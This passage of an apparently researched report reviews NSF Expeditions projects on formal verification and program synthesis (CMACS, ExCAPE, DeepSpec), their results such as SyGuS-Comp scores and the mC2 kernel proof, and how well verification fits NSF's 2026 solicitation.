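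Edmund Clarke of Carnegie Mellon, who had shared a Turing Award for work on model checking, led the 2009 project. NSF lists it as Formal Analysis of Complex Systems, but the team called it CMACS, for Computational Modeling and Analysis for Complex Systems. It was a five-year, $10 million project, according to the University of Maryland's *Next-Generation Model Checking and Abstract Interpretation* (2009). Maryland's share was $1.8 million. The other partners were Cornell, New York University, the City University of New York, Stony Brook University and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

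The team started from two established methods. In model checking, a tool works out every state that a simplified model of the system can reach and looks for a path to a bad one. If the simplification preserves every fault of the relevant kind and the tool finds no such path, the real system is free of that kind of fault. If the tool finds a path, the fault may be real or come from the simplification. For example, a model that records only whether each number is zero can't distinguish 1 from 2, so the tool may report an error that could occur only if they were equal. The researchers then have to refine the model and try again.

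Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with categories. To check whether a program could divide by zero, a tool might track only whether each number is positive, negative or zero. The sum of two positive numbers is positive, so dividing by it is safe. The sum of a positive and a negative number could be positive, negative or zero, so the tool can't rule out division by zero.

Engineers already used both methods on digital circuits and embedded software, the programs built into devices such as car brakes. Clarke's team wanted to extend them to systems that change continuously or partly by chance. Stony Brook University's *Next-Generation Model Checking and Abstract Interpretation* lists three test problems. Two are medical, the course of pancreatic cancer and the onset of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). Only the third, the behavior of control systems in cars and aircraft,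 is about the safety of engineered systems.

Stony Brook's $1.86 million came from the 2009 economic stimulus act, and its part of the project ran for six years, until August 2015. The stimulus money may have complicated the partnership. Clarke (2011), in *CMACS*, told a project meeting that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory would join only in May 2011, twenty months after the start, because of legal problems with the stimulus act and with export controls on military technology.

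The project's aims are much better documented than its results. We found no figures on what the methods achieved for the cancer, heart or vehicle problems, and no evidence that anyone still used the project's tools in 2025 or 2026.

### ExCAPE: programs written from specifications

A CMACS tool would analyze a system that someone had already designed. In the 2012 project, ExCAPE (Expeditions in Computer Augmented Program Engineering), Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania wanted tools to write part of the program as well. Programmers still did this work by hand, and Alur told Penn Today (2012) that it had hardly changed in 20 or 30 years.

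NSF gave the team $10 million over five years. Penn's partners were Cornell, MIT, Rice, UCLA, UC Berkeley and the universities of Illinois, Maryland and Michigan. NSF's announcement describes a programmer and a synthesis tool working together to write software that meets its specification. The team also planned tutoring software, a summer school and a competition for synthesis tools.

The syntax-guided synthesis competition, SyGuS-Comp, produced the clearest numbers. Each problem consists of a logical formula that a function must satisfy and a grammar that limits how the function may be written. For example, a formula might require *f*(*x*, *y*) to be at least *x*, at least *y*, and equal to one of them. If the grammar allows comparisons and "if" statements, a tool could answer "if *x* ≥ *y* then *x*, else *y*", which returns the larger number. The organizers then check that the answer obeys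 the grammar and use another program to verify that it satisfies the formula for all inputs.

*SyGuS-Comp 2016* (2016) reports that the winning tool in the first competition, in 2014, solved 126 of 241 problems, or 52 percent. *SyGuS-Comp 2018* (Alur, Fisman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best tool in the 2018 general track solved 448 of 598, or 75 percent. The problems had changed, so these percentages don't cleanly measure progress. It is fairer to compare two versions of the same tool, CVC4, on the 2018 problems. The 2017 version solved 398 and the 2018 version solved 50 more, 44 of them about cryptographic circuits. No tool solved any of the 28 problems on choosing processor instructions.

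CVC4's developers worked at the University of Iowa and Stanford, which were not ExCAPE partners. ExCAPE therefore deserves credit for the contest, which gave the field a shared set of problems, but not for the winning tool. No information was found on the state of the competition or its tools in 2025 or 2026.

### DeepSpec: proofs that fit together

Andrew Appel's 2016 project, The Science of Deep Specification, was the most directly concerned with trustworthy software. It too received $10 million over five years. Princeton's partners were Penn, MIT and Yale. Penn's share was about $3.4 million, and its grant ran from December 2015 to November 2021, according to Grantome, a website that lists research grants.

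The team wanted to connect proofs about different parts of a computer system. Suppose one group proves that a C program is correct, and another proves that a compiler preserves the meaning of C programs when it translates them for a processor. Together, the proofs show that the translated program is correct, but only if both groups use the same definition of C. In an early presentation, DeepSpec (2016) called such a shared specification "two-sided", because people rely on it both when building a component and when using that component. A deep specification also had to be formal, detailed enough to describe complex behavior, and tied to the actual code by computer-checked proofs.

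Two of the main components already existed. Xavier Leroy of the French institute Inria had developed CompCert, a verified C compiler. When other researchers tested CompCert and the popular C compilers with random programs, they found a class of bugs in every compiler except CompCert. Zhong Shao's group at Yale had developed CertiKOS, a framework for building verified operating system kernels, the core programs that control the hardware and keep other programs apart.

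Gu, Shao and colleagues used CertiKOS to build mC2, a kernel of 6,500 lines of code, and proved that it meets its specification even when several processors run it at once (*Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels*, 2019). The specifications and proofs came to about 95,000 lines, or roughly 15 for each line of the kernel. The work on concurrency took about two person-years, on top of two for an earlier single-processor kernel.

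The proof exposed a bug that all the team's tests had missed. The kernel used a lock that works like the ticket machine at a shop counter. Each processor takes a number and waits while the number being served is lower than its own. After 4,294,967,295, the numbers start again from 0. A processor that drew 0 would not wait, because the number being served could not be lower than 0. It would take the lock even if another processor still held it, and the two could then corrupt each other's data. The lock is safe if each processor instead waits until the number being served equals its own.

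Gu and colleagues had no verified storage system and did not verify the code that starts the machine. DeepSpec deserves only part of the credit for the kernel, because the work began in a project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the first paper on it appeared in 2016, the year after DeepSpec started. *CertiKOS* (Shao 2018) acknowledges two DARPA programs and two NSF programs, including Expeditions.

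Researchers still cite these systems. *Ghost in the Android Shell* (2025) counts CertiKOS and CompCert among the successes of formal verification, and the January 2026 version of the survey by Huang and colleagues includes both CompCert and mC2. In the survey, "deployed" covers any system that people can obtain on the web, so mC2's inclusion does not show that anyone depends on it. Coq, the program that checked the mC2 proofs, is still in use, now under the name Rocq.

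Such proofs now take much less work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching kernel from MIT with 6,657 lines of code, almost exactly the size of mC2. This took 102 days, including building their framework, or about seven person-months if both worked on it full time. They found 11 bugs in the kernel.

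The xv6 proof covers the file system and the startup code, which the mC2 proof leaves out. But Gu and colleagues proved that every request to mC2 eventually gets an answer, while the xv6 proof shows that the system never does anything wrong, not that it keeps making progress. The xv6 proof is much longer, at 1.6 million lines, but Rocq checks it, so nobody has to read it.

This means a verification team would now have trouble justifying seven years and $15 million to verify one more small kernel. But deciding what to prove still takes expert work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall approach and were heavily involved in the specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. So DeepSpec's original problem, getting many components to share specifications, looks like a better basis for a large proposal than the labor of writing proofs.

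### Three awards or six

The count of three includes only projects whose main aim is to develop ways to prove that systems meet a specification or to generate programs that do. Three later projects come close to qualifying.

The University of California, Berkeley's 2018 project, Secure, Real-Time Decisions on Live Data, is about trustworthy systems but not verification. Ion Stoica's team set out to build open-source tools for AI systems that make fast, secure and explainable decisions, according to EMSNow's *NSF invests $30 million to pursue transformative advances*. That description does not mention proofs or formal specifications.

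MIT's 2020 project, Understanding the World Through Code, is harder to classify because NSF's award list gives little more than the title. The project may well use program synthesis, since its leader, Armando Solar-Lezama, co-wrote the report on the 2017 SyGuS competition. Judging by the title, though, it aims to use code to understand other things, not to make code reliable.

The weakest candidate is the project on learning-directed operating systems led by the University of Texas at Austin. CertiKOS was also about operating systems, but NSF describes the Texas project entirely in terms of performance, energy and the sharing of hardware among programs. The goal is to replace hand-designed rules with machine learning. That could make the system harder to verify, since engineers would have to specify what a learned rule may do.

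| Rule for counting a project | Projects added | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim is to prove or generate systems that meet a specification | CMACS, ExCAPE, DeepSpec | 3 |
| Or the title names security | Berkeley 2018 | 4 |
| Or the title refers to code or operating systems | MIT 2020, Texas 2024 | 6 |

A count of six is already generous. A looser rule would include projects that only touch on the subject, such as Stanford's 2008 mobile internet platform, which was meant to be secure, or MIT's 2012 printable robots project, whose team planned specification tools.

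### From awards to priorities

The awards give some reason to think that NSF values verification. Verification projects won in three separate rounds, each with a different lead researcher and under a different head of CISE (Wing, Farnam Jahanian and Kurose). One official's taste, such as Wing's own interest in formal methods, can't explain all three. NSF also lists "Formal methods/verification" among eight past topics of the program.

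But that list covers only the winners. Judging by their titles in the same way, robotics and molecular programming also have three awards each, and sustainability has five. The three verification wins were also not fully independent, since Cornell and Maryland took part in both CMACS and ExCAPE, and Penn and MIT took part in both ExCAPE and DeepSpec.

The larger problem is that the number of verification proposals is unknown, because teams choose their own subjects and NSF does not publish the proposals it rejects. If one proposal in ten was about verification, reviewers with no preference for or against the subject would have given it about three of 30 awards. If the share was one in fifty, three awards would suggest a strong preference for verification. If it was one in five, three awards would be a poor result.

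The lack of verification awards since 2016 is also hard to interpret. NSF made 19 awards through 2016 and 11 afterward, and all three verification awards were among the first 19. If the three had been distributed at random among the 30, all of them would still fall in the first 19 about 24 percent of the time. Because each round has two to four awards, a topic can disappear for years without any change of policy.

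NSF also funds verification outside Expeditions. Its Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program helped fund CertiKOS. Its program on cyber-physical systems supported work close to that of CMACS, as CPS-VO's *Statistical Model Checking of High-Dimensional Cyber-Controlled Systems* shows. A newer grant, listed by OpenGrants, funds methods that infer specifications from documentation and use them to guide AI tools that write code. An ordinary CISE team grant would also be enough for many verification projects. No current total for NSF's verification spending was found, so the share that Expeditions provided is unknown.

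### The research areas NSF named in 2026

The 2026 solicitation is better evidence of what NSF wants now, because officials wrote it before seeing any proposals. NSF suggests work on new architectures and hardware for intelligence, on robotics, and on communication networks. It also asks for rigorous theories of how systems learn and "can be interpreted", which would help explain why a trained model behaves as it does. Under neuroscience-inspired research, it mentions "behavioral steering", or influencing how such a system acts. Interpretation and steering both matter for AI safety, but NSF names neither verification nor security. The shorter notice NSF published to attract applicants also leaves out interpretation and steering.

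The list is only a suggestion, so a verification team may still apply, but NSF's examples of past success are less encouraging. Besides Stanford's mobile internet project, NSF chose RoboBees, Harvard's 2009 project on insect-sized flying robots, and AMPLab, Berkeley's 2012 project on analyzing very large amounts of data. It credits RoboBees with patents and with discoveries that may help in surgery, and AMPLab with several startups. It did not choose CMACS or ExCAPE, which won in the same two rounds.

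All three examples led to technologies or companies that NSF can cite. A verification team could make a similar case with a compiler or kernel that industry uses, and companies have begun to do this kind of work themselves. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026) describe verifying a hypervisor, the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on a shared server, and credit decades of academic research. Of the areas NSF lists, theories of how systems learn are the closest fit for verification. A team that wanted to prove properties of trained models could apply under that heading, but one that worked on compilers or kernels would have to argue for a subject NSF doesn't list.
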